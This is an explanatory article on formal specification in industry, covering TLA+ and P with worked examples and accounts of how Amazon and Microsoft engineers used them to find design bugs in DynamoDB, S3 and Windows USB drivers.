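# Who writes formal specifications at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and similar firms

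## What a formal specification is and what work it takes to write one

A formal specification states, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what a computer system must or must not do. Software firms write them for the parts of their systems where a rare mistake would do serious damage, such as databases, storage services, access control and cryptography. Because the language is exact, a tool can search the specification for design mistakes before anyone writes the code, and engineers can later compare the code with it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and MongoDB have all published accounts of this work. Now that AI systems write code and proofs, those accounts are also evidence of how much specification work people can do and who can do it.

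A formal specification differs from the tests, design documents and code that programmers already write. A test runs the code on chosen inputs and checks the results, so it covers only the executions that took place. Tests easily miss timing faults. In a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard, an engineer on Amazon's DynamoDB database, said of one such fault that a unit test might run a million times without producing the order of events that triggers it. A design document describes the intended behaviour in prose, which people interpret differently and no tool can search exhaustively. Code is exact, but it fixes one way of getting a result. In *A High-Level View of TLA+*, Lamport gives the example of the greatest common divisor, which a specification can define as the largest positive integer that divides both numbers, without saying how to compute it.

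The example below uses TLA+, a language Leslie Lamport designed in the 1990s. Amazon engineers have used it to model S3, DynamoDB and other services. TLA+ describes a system as states and permitted steps between them. A state gives a value to every variable, and a behaviour is a sequence of states. *Intro to TLA+ for the LLM Era* (Davis, 2026) defines a specification as the set of allowed behaviours. In practice, engineers write a model, which is a simplified description of how the system behaves, and then write the properties they want the model to have.

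### A lock that expires

Suppose several machines edit one file in shared storage. Each must take a lock before it reads the file, changes it and writes it back. If a machine crashes while it holds the lock, no other machine can ever take it, so designers usually use a lease, which is a lock with a time limit.

In a critique of Redlock, a locking algorithm for the Redis data store, Kleppmann (2016) described how a lock can fail. Client A takes the lock and then pauses, perhaps because its language runtime has stopped the program to reclaim memory. Such pauses have occasionally lasted minutes. The lock expires and client B takes it. Then A resumes and writes to the file without detecting that its lock has expired. The database HBase once had this bug.

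In TLA+ the whole situation fits in eleven lines:

```
---- MODULE Lease ----
VARIABLES holder, free, ready, writer
vars == <<holder, free, ready, writer>>

Init == holder = "none" /\ free = TRUE /\ ready = {} /\ writer = "none"

Take(c)  == free /\ holder' = c /\ free' = FALSE /\ ready' = ready \cup {c} /\ writer' = "none"
Expire   == ~free /\ free' = TRUE /\ writer' = "none" /\ UNCHANGED <<holder, ready>>
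Write(c) == c \in ready /\ writer' = c /\ ready' = ready \ {c} /\ UNCHANGED <<holder, free>>

Next == Expire \/ \E c \in {"A", "B"} : Take(c) \/ Write(c)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

OnlyHolderWrites == writer # "none" => writer = holder
====
```

The first and last lines mark the beginning and end of the module. The others read as follows.

- `VARIABLES` lists the four variables. `holder` is the client that took the lock most recently. `free` is true when a client may take the lock. `ready` is the set of clients that have taken the lock and not yet written. `writer` is the client that wrote in the latest step, if any did.
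- `vars` is shorthand for all four. The sign `==` means "is defined as".
- `Init` is the starting state: no holder, a free lock, nobody ready and nobody writing. The sign `/\` means "and".
- `Take(c)` is the step in which client `c` takes the lock. A variable with a prime mark has its value after the step. The unprimed `free` is therefore a condition for the step, and the rest describes the result: `c` becomes the holder, the lock is no longer free, and `c` joins the ready set.
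- `Expire` makes a lock that is not free (`~free`) free again. `UNCHANGED` covers the variables that keep their values.
- `Write(c)` allows any client in the ready set to write, and removes it from the set.
- `Next` collects the permitted steps: the lock expires, or (`\/`) some client, A or B, takes the lock or writes.
- `Spec` is the set of behaviours that start in `Init` and in which every step either satisfies `Next` or changes nothing.
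- `OnlyHolderWrites` is the invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. If a client has just written, that client is the current holder. The sign `#` means "is not equal to", and `=>` means "implies".

Four steps are enough to break it:

| Step | holder | free | ready | writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | true | {} | none |
| A takes the lock | A | false | {A} | none |
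| The lock expires | A | true | {A} | none |
| B takes the lock | B | false | {A, B} | none |
| A writes | B | false | {B} | A |

In the last row the writer is A and the holder is B. A pause is a stretch in which A takes no step while others do, so the model needs no separate step for it. The model also has no clock. `Expire` can happen at any moment after a client takes the lock, so the model covers every time limit and every length of pause. Hochstein (2025), in *Locks, leases, fencing tokens, FizzBee!*, modelled a similar lease with a global clock and a limit of ten ticks, and also found two clients inside at once.

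### Safety and liveness

`OnlyHolderWrites` is a safety property, which means it requires that nothing bad ever happens. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) defines a safety property as one that a behaviour satisfies if and only if every finite beginning of that behaviour satisfies it. Anyone who finds a violation can therefore point to the step where it occurred, which here is A's write.

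A liveness property means that something good eventually happens. In Lamport's definition, any finite sequence of states can continue in a way that satisfies the property, so no finite record can refute it. A liveness property for the lock is `[]<>free`, where `[]` means "always" and `<>` means "eventually". Together they mean that at every point, the lock will be free then or later. The model above does not have this property, because `Spec` permits a behaviour in which A takes the lock and nothing happens afterwards. Adding the fairness condition `WF_vars(Expire)` to `Spec` removes that behaviour, because a lock that remains able to expire must then eventually do so. Lamport credits Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider with the result that every property is a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and".

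The lock has a time limit to ensure liveness. When Hochstein modelled a plain lock with no limit, the tool found a deadlock in which one client crashed while holding the lock and the other waited forever. Adding the limit removed the deadlock but allowed the safety violation. Kleppmann similarly objects that Redlock depends on timing for safety, whereas sound algorithms for unreliable networks depend on it only for liveness and stay safe however badly the clocks behave. Redlock runs on five machines and grants the lock to whichever client gets a majority. If client 1 locks machines A, B and C, and C's clock then jumps forward, the lock on C expires early and client 2 can lock C, D and E, so both clients have a majority.

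Many engineers check only safety. Lamport considers this a reasonable start because, in practice, errors where a system does something wrong are more common and harder to find than errors where it fails to act.

### Model checking and proof

Model checking is an automatic search through the states of a model for a violation. The TLA+ model checker, TLC, starts from the initial states, applies `Next` to generate their successors, and keeps a fingerprint of every state to avoid visiting it twice. It searches breadth first, so when an invariant is broken, it finds one of the shortest sequences of steps to the bad state. Davis points out that this helps a lot with diagnosis, because an engineer can read a 4-step trace far more easily than a 100-step one.

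With two clients, the lock model has 29 reachable states. Models of real systems often have infinitely many, so the engineer has to cap the number of machines, messages or steps. Sergey tells students in the university course *Specifying Systems in TLA+* that such a search gives high confidence but no assurance that all bugs are gone. Most design bugs seem to appear in small cases, but the engineer has to judge how small. According to *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024), a study of the coordination service ZooKeeper, the central difficulty is that a model close enough to the code to catch code-level bugs has too many states to search.

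A proof has no such cap. Adding the requirement `c = holder` to `Write(c)` makes the invariant hold, and the argument is short. At the start `writer` is "none", which satisfies the invariant. `Take` and `Expire` both set `writer` to "none". `Write(c)` sets `writer` to `c` only if `c` is the holder, and it doesn't change the holder. So no permitted step can break the invariant, however many clients there are.

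Real protocols are seldom this easy to prove. Usually the property can't be proved step by step on its own, and the author has to find a stronger invariant that can. The TLA+ proof system, described in *TLA Proofs* (2016), splits a proof into small obligations and passes them to automatic provers. In *A primer on formal verification and TLA+*, Vanlightly (2023) says that proof takes considerably more effort than model checking, and chooses model checking because it fits into a busy schedule. A few teams have extended their proofs to running programs, as Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues did in *IronFleet* at Microsoft Research and others did for the seL4 operating system kernel.

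### From a checked model to running code

The obvious way to implement the repaired design is to test whether the client still has the lock and, if so, write to the file. The model treats the test and the write as a single indivisible step, but the program performs them as two, and Kleppmann warns that a pause can fall between them. The program can then corrupt the file even though the model passes and the proof is valid, because TLC checks only the model.

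Closing this gap requires conformance checking, which means testing or proving that the running code behaves as its specification allows. One way is to record what the program does and check that the specification permits each recorded step. The ZooKeeper researchers checked existing Java code for discrepancies with its specification. They ruled out rewriting the code in a language built for proofs because most of the developers who maintain it have little expertise in formal methods.

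A DynamoDB outage in October 2025 had much in common with the lock. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, automated workers install successive plans for the service's network addresses. Each worker checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one installed. One worker fell so far behind that its check was out of date when it overwrote a newer plan with its old one. Another worker's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, which left the address record empty. For almost three hours, customers in Northern Virginia had trouble reaching the database.

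Howard's team had no formal model of this subsystem. After the outage they wrote one in TLA+ from old design documents and code comments, with help from Amazon's AI assistant, Q. According to Howard in Kazuya's transcript, the original design turned out to be correct. The code had gradually come to differ from it in small details, so a model written at the outset would not necessarily have prevented the outage.

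### The jobs inside specification work

"Writing the specification" covers at least six jobs, and different people may do them. One is deciding what should be true. Kleppmann's fix for the lock is a fencing token, a number that rises each time a client takes the lock. A gets 33 and B gets 34. Every write carries its client's number, and the storage server refuses a write whose number is lower than one it has already accepted. Hochstein modelled this, and the checker still found a violation. If A's late write arrives before B's first one, the server has not yet accepted a higher number, so it accepts A's write. Tokens therefore do not restore `OnlyHolderWrites`, as the last row of the table above shows.

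Kleppmann agreed when Hochstein asked him. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that the server still accepts writes in the right order. Hochstein replied that mutual exclusion is about overlap, so order is irrelevant. He and the commenter agree on how the mechanism works but want different guarantees from it, and no tool can determine which guarantee a given application needs. If only writes to the shared file carry tokens, B can read the file, A's late write can land, and B can then write back its edited copy of the older contents. A's change is lost even though the server accepted the writes in the right order. Kleppmann's closing advice, to enforce tokens on every access, would prevent this, because B's read would have given the server token 34 before A's write arrived. Hochstein had read Kleppmann's article years earlier but noticed the gap only when he built the model.

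A property can also be true but useless. `~free => holder # "none"` holds in all 29 states of the lock model because `Take` sets both variables together. Wayne (2026), in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, reports this weakness in almost every AI-written specification he sees. One project defined an import rule as "P or Q" and then checked that the rule fails when P and Q are both false. Wayne thinks the useful properties are those that can fail through concurrency or through causes several steps apart.

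Expressing the decision formally is a different skill. In TLA+, `x' = 5` is a comparison that is true or false of a given step, although it looks like an instruction, as the tutorial Learn TLA+ explains. Variables don't keep their values by default, so if a step leaves one out, TLC stops with an error. Hochstein found it easy to start with FizzBee, a specification language that looks like Python, but he had used a similar notation before. He expects that newcomers will still have to learn to think in state machines. AI now does a good part of this work. For *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) began by having ChatGPT translate someone else's model of the DynamoDB fault from another language.

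The person checking a specification sets the limits of the search, chooses its assumptions and interprets the resulting traces. FizzBee's default assumption is that a process can crash after any statement. This puzzled Hochstein at first, but it also exposed the deadlock. Assumptions about time need the same care. *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023) accepts ordinary clock timeouts in a lease design, partly because the cluster expelled any machine whose clock had drifted far from the average.

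Connecting the model to the code takes someone who knows both. When Howard's team had Q compare their model with the production source, some of the differences it listed were simplifications in the model, such as a fixed queue of plans where the real system keeps generating them. Others had caused the outage, and engineers had to work out which were which. Reviewing a specification means checking whether its formulas capture what the team intended, and it can fail in very basic ways. One of the specifications that Wayne examined did not compile, so its author had evidently never run it. The last job is keeping the specification current, which continues for as long as the code changes. Every change can introduce the kind of mismatch between model and code that DynamoDB's engineers found, and nobody will see it unless someone repeats the comparison.

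The questions for each firm are therefore whether a product engineer or a formal methods specialist did each job, what that person had to learn first, how much time the work took, including upkeep, and what problems the work revealed in the design or code that tests and reviews had missed. A formal methods specialist here means someone whose main work or training is specification and proof.

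## Amazon engineers' TLA+ models of S3, DynamoDB and other services

Engineers at AWS began using TLA+ in 2011. Six of them, Chris Newcombe, Tim Rath, Fan Zhang, Bogdan Munteanu, Marc Brooker and Michael Deardeuff, described the work in a technical report, *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), and in a magazine article with nearly the same text, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). They worked on Amazon's cloud services and wrote the models themselves. In *Getting into formal specification, and getting my team into it too* (2022), Brooker contrasts himself with the "actual formal methods experts" who joined the company later.

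### The search for a method

Newcombe started this work because he was unhappy with several distributed systems (systems that run on many machines exchanging messages) that he had designed or reviewed. The systems were successful, but bugs persisted. Checks in the code detected the symptoms of bugs, and other mechanisms limited the damage, but neither could help once a bug had permanently destroyed a customer's data. Newcombe therefore wanted to prevent such bugs from arising.

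At first Newcombe didn't consider formal methods, because engineers widely believed that such methods worked only on tiny problems and returned little for the effort. He changed his mind after reading a paper by Pamela Zave, who had used Alloy, a modelling language with an automatic analyser, to find serious bugs in Chord, an influential distributed system from MIT. Newcombe tried Alloy on a concurrent algorithm and liked much of it, but found no practical way to represent rich data structures, such as variable-length sequences of nested records.

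He then came across a TLA+ specification in the appendix of a paper on Paxos, a standard algorithm that lets machines agree on a value even when some of them fail. Newcombe had some confidence that TLA+ would suit real systems because Lamport had designed both it and Paxos, and because engineers at the computer maker DEC had used it on the memory protocols of their Alpha processors. He specified his test algorithm again, this time in TLA+. Both Alloy and TLA+ could handle it, but Newcombe and colleagues say several of Amazon's later models would have been infeasible in Alloy.

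Around 2011, Brooker was working on Elastic Block Store (EBS), which provides virtual disks to rented servers. Part of its code compared four records of each disk's state and tried to bring them into agreement. The code would run well for months, then a network fault would set off many strange failures at once, and each repair tended to break something else. His team spent a day drawing every state and transition on a whiteboard. This simplified the code a great deal, but Brooker still couldn't tell whether the transitions would always bring the records into agreement. He used Alloy for a while, then Spin, another model checker, but he never became comfortable with Spin. In about 2012 he heard Newcombe and Rath give a talk on TLA+, and he used it heavily on EBS for the next couple of years.

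### The DynamoDB replication bug

Newcombe had trouble persuading colleagues at first, because engineers had almost no time for a new method unless they badly needed one. That need arose with DynamoDB, which Amazon launched in January 2012. DynamoDB keeps copies of each customer's data in several data centres and offers strong consistency, meaning that a read returns the latest completed write. Rath had created the mechanisms that keep the copies synchronized and tolerate failures.

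He had already checked them in several ways. He ran the production code over a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and put the system through long stress tests on real hardware. He also wrote detailed informal proofs of the design (mathematical arguments in ordinary prose), which exposed several bugs in early versions.

Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. He ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines with eight cores each. A small, complicated part of the algorithm passed. When he checked the broader algorithm, TLC found that the database could lose data if a particular series of failures and recovery steps interleaved with other work. The shortest sequence leading to the loss has 35 steps. Amazon has not released the model, so outsiders can't examine those steps.

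The length of the sequence largely explains why design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the bug. If only two events were possible at each point, there would be about 34 billion different sequences of 35 events, and each test run follows just one. Reviewers miss very rare combinations because they rely on their own experience to think of what could go wrong. TLC checks unlikely states as reliably as likely ones, within its limits.

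Even very rare bugs can occur often at Amazon's scale. S3, its main storage service, was by then handling 1.1 million requests per second, a rate at which a one-in-a-billion coincidence happens about every fifteen minutes. Rath made a similar point in a comment on *Challenges in Designing at Scale*, a blog post by James Hamilton, a senior Amazon engineer. He wrote that a bug of this type might stay hidden for years at low traffic but appear within months or days as traffic grows. He doubted that any amount of thinking would have found his bugs, but they were easy to understand and fix once TLC had printed the traces.

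The model checker later found two other serious bugs in other algorithms. After the launch, Rath added a new feature, data migration between data centres, to the existing specification, and TLC found a subtle bug in his first design for it. He believes the TLA+ work was more reliable than his informal proofs and took less time. The comparison is probably slightly biased towards TLA+, since he wrote the specification after the proofs, when he already knew the algorithm thoroughly.

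### From one team to seven

After the DynamoDB result, the advocates presented TLA+ to other engineers at Amazon in a talk called "Debugging Designs", a title they chose because engineers think in terms of debugging rather than verification. They described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". They also didn't explain that TLA stands for "temporal logic of actions", because the name makes the method sound harder than it is. Even their published article contains no TLA+, because they thought the unfamiliar syntax would put readers off.

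An S3 team asked for help immediately after the talk. The team had documented a new network algorithm in large, complicated state diagrams and was thinking of writing a Java program to try every possible execution, which would have been a model checker for a single algorithm. Zhang instead wrote two versions of a specification over a couple of weeks. She worked faster in PlusCal, a notation that resembles an ordinary programming language and that a tool translates into TLA+. TLC found two subtle bugs and confirmed her fixes. She then used the model to try new features and optimisations, and TLC quickly showed that some would have introduced bugs.

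After this, managers began to recommend TLA+ to other teams working on S3, and Zhang helped teach them. Munteanu, one of the engineers, first modeled an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. He spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the model, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but when Munteanu added it to the model, TLC found a different sequence of events that caused the same problem. The team needed a stronger fix, which passed the model check.

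Brooker and Deardeuff taught themselves TLA+ after seeing internal presentations. Deardeuff found a critical bug in one of AWS's most important new algorithms. Newcombe wrote his own specification of the same algorithm in a very different style and found the same bug. Their paper cites this as evidence that the benefits of TLA+ do not depend much on who writes the specification. The comparison is useful, but it covers only one algorithm and two engineers who were enthusiastic about the method.

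By 2014 seven teams were using TLA+. Executives encouraged teams to write specifications for new features and major design changes, and managers set aside engineering time for TLA+ in their annual plans. Brooker recalled that colleagues still had to be persuaded one by one. TLA+ appealed most to people who believed that software could be correct but doubted that they could make it so unaided. Some colleagues thought correct software was unachievable, and others had not yet had enough trouble with bugs to want help.

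### What the models found

The technical report's table lists results for six components but omits who wrote each specification, so the fourth column below comes from matching each row with the accounts in the report's text.

| System | Component | Lines, without comments | Likely writer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Fault-tolerant low-level network algorithm | 804, PlusCal | Zhang | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
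| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645, PlusCal | Munteanu | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939, TLA+ | Rath | 3 bugs, some needing traces of 35 steps |
| EBS | Volume management | 102, PlusCal | Brooker | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223, PlusCal | Deardeuff | More confidence; missed a liveness bug |
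| Internal lock manager | Fault-tolerant replication and reconfiguration | 318, TLA+ | Deardeuff, with a separate model by Newcombe | 1 bug; verified an aggressive optimisation |

In total, the models run to about 3,000 lines and revealed ten bugs, not counting those in proposed fixes and optimisations. They are tiny compared with the services, and the shortest revealed as many bugs as the longest. One model covered a lock-free data structure, which lets several threads change shared data without waiting for a lock. It failed to reveal a liveness bug because the engineers had used TLC to check only safety, as is common.

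The Amazon engineers write that formal methods found bugs they could not have found with any other technique they know. This is their judgement, which they could not measure because Amazon did not have a second team spend the same weeks on more testing. Months of testing had already uncovered Munteanu's bug before he modelled it. The stronger evidence from his case is that the fix passed review but failed when checked with TLC. The claim is more believable for DynamoDB, which had a long record of reviews and tests before it was modelled.

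All six authors were enthusiasts. Newcombe, quoted in Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+*, calls TLA+ the most valuable thing he has learned in his career. The authors count ten systems on which Amazon used TLA+ and say that it added significant value on every one, but the table covers only a selection. They don't report the total hours spent or how many engineers tried TLA+ and gave up. Newcombe confirmed in the online discussion of his companion paper, *Why Amazon Chose TLA+* (2014), that the specifications of Amazon's systems are not available outside the company. The public can read only his comparison of TLA+ and Alloy, which models two algorithms for keeping database transactions from interfering with each other. Still, the authors reported the missed liveness bug, which a purely promotional account would have left out, and an engineer's colleagues can check a failing trace step by step.

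### Optimisation, documentation and other benefits

Amazon engineers used TLA+ models to make systems faster as well as to find bugs. Engineers often add a lock or insist on a strict order of messages because they are not sure the system would be correct without it, and these precautions slow the system down. With a model, an engineer can remove one and run TLC again to see whether any property fails. The Amazon engineers say they removed or narrowed locks and relaxed message ordering in this way, which they would not have dared to do without a model. In one case, Newcombe turned a colleague's prose design into specifications at two levels of detail and came to understand it well enough to propose a change that made writes much faster.

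The technical report gives no figures for these gains, but a later survey, Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, gives one. Engineers used TLA+ and a newer language called P to model the protocol that commits transactions in Aurora, another Amazon database. They found a way to reduce a commit across several machines from two network round trips to one and a half without giving up any safety property.

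Writing the properties first also changes how engineers design. They usually begin with the case in which nothing fails, then list things that might go wrong. But for a TLA+ model, they have to state what must always be true and what they assume about the network, disks and machines. They then describe every kind of failure as a possible step, and TLC combines them. Munteanu's second model revealed no bugs but exposed important ambiguities in an algorithm's documentation.

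The finished specification can serve as documentation. New engineers can read and run a few hundred lines, whereas the code is too large to absorb quickly and may not match the intended design. In *Fifteen Years of TLA+*, Brooker (2024) quotes his team's judgement that precise documentation of protocols was perhaps the most useful of the three ways it used TLA+, ahead of model checking. Amazon engineers also found that TLA+ works well for designing a database schema whose rules are too complicated for the usual constraints.

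### What the models leave out

Some of the worst failures in a large service violate none of the properties that engineers normally specify in TLA+. For example, a server may pause briefly to reclaim memory, and its clients may stop waiting and resend their requests. The extra load slows the server further, which causes more repeats. Every request may still get an answer eventually, so the system violates no safety property and no ordinary liveness property, yet customers can't use it. An engineer could specify a maximum response time in TLA+, but the property would be unrealistic because Amazon's disks, operating systems and networks guarantee no such maximum. In 2014 the Amazon engineers who described this problem knew of no feasible way to predict it from a model.

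The problem persisted for at least a decade after the paper was published. Brooker and Desai call these collapses one of the most important causes of cloud outages and say the tools for understanding them are still at an early stage. Amazon increasingly relies on simulation to study them, sometimes by adding probabilities to its existing TLA+ and P models and running those.

The second large gap is between the model and the program. Engineers most often asked how they could know that the code correctly implements the verified design. The authors answer that they do not know, and they knew of no tool that could check or generate code for systems as large as theirs. They say the model helps indirectly, because an engineer who understands the design is more likely to code it properly, and because the model's invariants can become assertions, which are checks inside the running program. MIT's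 *Notes for 6.826 lecture 2*, written for a course that assigns the article, describe Amazon's work as "about design, not correctness".

Amazon's engineers did not prove their designs correct. In the 2015 part of the online discussion, Newcombe said that finding the stronger invariants a proof usually needs would take him an unreasonable amount of work, even for his own algorithms. He also knew of no industrial specification whose author had shown that a detailed design implements a more abstract one, although TLA+ supports this. Engineers instead wrote a list of properties and checked them, and he thought they would need much more education to do better. The Amazon record is therefore good evidence that product engineers can write and check models, but it offers no evidence that they could also have written proofs.

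Even when no proof is required, the engineer has to decide what belongs in the model, which Newcombe and colleagues call a difficult skill that takes thoughtful practice. For example, Demirbas's first model of the October 2025 DynamoDB outage, described in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, treated each worker's whole job as one indivisible step, so checking it could not reveal the fault. TLC found the fault when he split the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up old ones.

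Engineers must first decide which parts of a service to model. DynamoDB's engineers kept their specification of the replication protocol up to date. Markus (2025), in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, quotes their 2022 account of adding each relevant new feature to it and rerunning the model checker. But the outage began in the separate system that manages network addresses, for which they had no model. Felipe Oliveira Carvalho suggested in the same discussion that checking an address record and then updating it in a separate step had worked for so long that nobody expected trouble.

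### Learning time and later use

According to the article's best-known figure, engineers of every grade, from new recruits to senior "principal" engineers, needed only two to three weeks to learn TLA+ from scratch and get useful results. Some did it on evenings and weekends, without help. Rath and Munteanu each took about two weeks to learn the language and write a first model. These engineers already knew the systems, or at least the type of problem, very well. When Munteanu later worked at Dropbox, an engineer he advised on learning TLA+ told him that understanding the protocol took longer than learning the language.

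The figure covers only people who succeeded in learning TLA+. Anyone who gave up would have left no model to count, so it doesn't show how many failed. A group at AWS raised the same doubt. *TLA+ at AWS* (Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche, 2023) describes a typical user as an engineer with a hard concurrency problem who hears about TLA+, learns it alone in less than a week, fixes the design and moves on. The words "survival bias?" appear beside its observation that people learned quickly.

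Brooker, who succeeded, remembers the notation as an obstacle. The mathematics is only logic and basic set theory, but he found the operators and spacing rules odd. The printed documentation also uses different symbols from the ones an engineer types, so the `\E` in the lock model appears in print as ∃. He advises beginners to start with a problem where correctness matters to customers, because they need motivation to make the effort.

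The two accounts also differ on how common the practice became. The 2015 account said that Amazon routinely applied formal methods to complex software. In 2023, a search of the company's code found more than 100 TLA+ models, including some for S3, DynamoDB, EBS and the computing service Lambda, but Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche still called the use of TLA+ sporadic and ad hoc. They considered it excellent for exploring designs but weak at keeping models in line with code that large teams change continually. If an engineer fixes a protocol and then moves on, nobody is left to update the model.

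When Amazon tried to extend formal methods beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it. Brooker and Desai attribute this to the language's resemblance to mathematics, which most programmers don't use in their daily work. The early adopters had mostly volunteered, and the two or three weeks they took to learn TLA+ turned out to be a poor predictor for other engineers. From 2019 Amazon developed P as an alternative. Engineers using P describe a design as state machines exchanging messages, which was already how most of them thought about their services.

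## The P language, from Windows drivers to Amazon's storage services

P came to Amazon from Microsoft, where device-driver developers worked out its central idea before researchers turned it into a language. Microsoft's USB team was writing USB 3.0 drivers for Windows 8. The developers wanted the drivers to handle many tasks at once, for speed, but feared that the resulting timing bugs would crash customers' computers. Ankush Desai, one of P's main developers, described what they did in a podcast interview, Building Better Systems' *Episode #20*. They drew the design as state machines in a Microsoft diagram tool. A state machine describes a component as a set of states, with rules for how it responds to events in each state. The team then wrote a script to translate the diagrams for Zing, a model checker that Microsoft researchers had built, and found more than a hundred bugs.

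Desai and other researchers gave this notation exact semantics and wrote a compiler for it. The compiler turned the state machines into the driver's C code, and Zing searched the same machines for errors (Desai, Gupta and colleagues, *P*, 2013). The Windows developers therefore had no separate model of the control logic that could come to differ from the program. Functions that only processed data were still written in ordinary C, and Zing did not check them.

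By default, the checker requires every machine to handle every event that can reach it, in every state, unless the programmer has explicitly postponed or ignored that event. This rule suited the USB hub driver, which receives uncoordinated events from hardware, the operating system and other drivers, sometimes while the computer is powering down. The team found and fixed over 300 bugs, most of them caused by events that nobody had expected in a particular state. The largest machine had 1,919 states and 4,238 transitions, and checking it took five and a half hours.

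The new driver recognised devices 30% faster than the old one on average and had far fewer synchronisation problems. Its design was also new, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of P. The public had also been using the driver for only about a month. Desai and colleagues report that their earlier attempts to write such drivers directly ran into many synchronisation faults. They don't report how long the developers took to learn the method or write the machines.

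### How a P program is built

Two-phase commit is a standard way for several machines to agree on a database change. A coordinator asks every participant to vote, and it commits the change only if all of them vote yes. The example below simplifies a version in the P project's tutorial and adds a small specification:

```
type tVote = (voter: machine, yes: bool);
event eAsk;
event eVote: tVote;
event eCommit;
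event eAbort;

machine Coordinator {
  var agreed: set[machine];
  start state Asking {
    entry { TellAll(eAsk); goto Counting; }
  }
  state Counting {
    on eVote do (v: tVote) {
      if (!v.yes) { TellAll(eAbort); goto Done; }
      else {
        agreed += (v.voter);
        if (agreed == participants()) { TellAll(eCommit); goto Done; }
      }
    }
  }
  state Done { ignore eVote; }
}

spec CommitNeedsEveryVote observes eVote, eCommit {
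  var inFavour: set[machine];
  start state Watching {
    on eVote do (v: tVote) { if (v.yes) { inFavour += (v.voter); } }
    on eCommit do { assert inFavour == participants(); }
  }
}
```

The `event` lines declare the messages, and `tVote` records who voted and how. `Coordinator`, which is part of the design, sends the question to everyone through a helper function, `TellAll`, and then counts votes. It aborts on a single no and commits once every participant has agreed. In the state `Done` it ignores late votes, because the checker would otherwise report an unhandled event. A participant machine, omitted here, answers `eAsk` with a vote and waits for the outcome.

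The last block is a monitor, which P calls a spec machine. It specifies that no machine may send a commit until every participant has voted yes. A monitor observes an event at the moment a machine sends it. It can't send messages or create machines, so it can't affect the system, as the P manual explains. For a liveness property, the programmer marks a monitor's state as "hot", meaning that something the system must do, such as send a reply, is still pending. A run that never leaves the hot state violates the property.

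The P team uses the word "specification" only for monitors and calls the other machines the model. A third part, the test scenario, sets the environment, including how many machines take part and whether any fail. TLA+ engineers make the same distinctions, but they write both the design and the properties as logical formulas.

Suppose an engineer lets the coordinator commit as soon as two of three participants agree, and one participant votes no. The coordinator correctly aborts if the no arrives first or second, but if it arrives last, the coordinator has already sent `eCommit` with only two machines in favour, and the assertion fails. P's checker tries many orders of events and prints a trace of the failure that the engineer can replay. It concentrates on orders likely to cause trouble and doesn't try every one, so finding no failure doesn't prove the program correct.

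The monitor above is also too weak, because a coordinator that always aborted would satisfy it. The fuller version in the P tutorial requires that at least one participant refused before any abort and that every request eventually gets an answer. The tutorial warns that even this version falls short of true atomicity, because it doesn't check that the participants carried out the decision. The tutorial leaves the stronger property as an exercise.

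When the tutorial runs two clients at once, the checker reports a failure caused by the test client. Each client writes a value and expects to read the same value back, but the other client may have overwritten it. The engineer has to correct that expectation, not the protocol. In another scenario, one participant fails and the system deadlocks, a known weakness of two-phase commit. Familiar syntax makes these conditions easy to write down, but an engineer still has to work out which ones are right.

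P's users have to return to mathematical notation when they write proofs. Version 3.0 added a tool that can prove a property for any number of participants if the user supplies the stronger invariants the proof needs. In the P tutorial's proof of two-phase commit, one line states the main property, that if any participant has accepted the change, every participant wanted it. The proof also needs nineteen other invariants, written with "for all" and "implies", and a summary of what each loop does. Eight of the nineteen only establish that messages go to the right kind of machine, for example that no machine sends the coordinator a request to vote. The P team has also proved an internal Amazon version of the protocol, in which groups of machines each hold part of a database, but has not published the details.

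### S3's move to strong consistency

According to Brooker and Desai, the Amazon services that use P include S3, EBS, DynamoDB, Aurora, the in-memory database MemoryDB, the server-rental service EC2 and services for connected devices. Their main example is S3, which until December 2020 occasionally returned an old version of an object that a customer had just replaced.

The cause was the cache that S3 uses to look up information about each object. *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, explains that a write could go through one part of the cache while a read went through another. Such cases were extremely rare, but customers who analysed data in S3 built their own systems to catch them. Netflix, for example, kept a second record in DynamoDB.

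Amazon's engineers wanted to remove the problem without giving up the cache, so they added a component called a witness, which is notified of every write. Before using its copy of a record, the cache checks with the witness whether the copy is out of date. If so, it discards the copy and reads from the underlying storage. The design has to work when many customers read, write and delete the same object at once, and when some machines fail.

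According to P's *Case Studies*, Amazon modelled all the core protocols involved in this change. Brooker and Desai say that the S3 team removed several design bugs early and could safely adopt risky optimisations, but they don't describe the bugs or say exactly how many there were. The P team reports three bugs in the model of a different system, the protocol that installs software updates on connected devices. Those bugs pointed to possible faults in the real code. Amazon published a much fuller record for TLA+ in 2014.

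The best evidence of the effort involved comes from Vogels's blog, which says that verifying S3's new consistency took more work than implementing it. The verification included proofs of the cache algorithm, integration tests, and model checking of both the design and the runnable code. The post doesn't mention P by name or break down the effort by method, so P's share is unknown.

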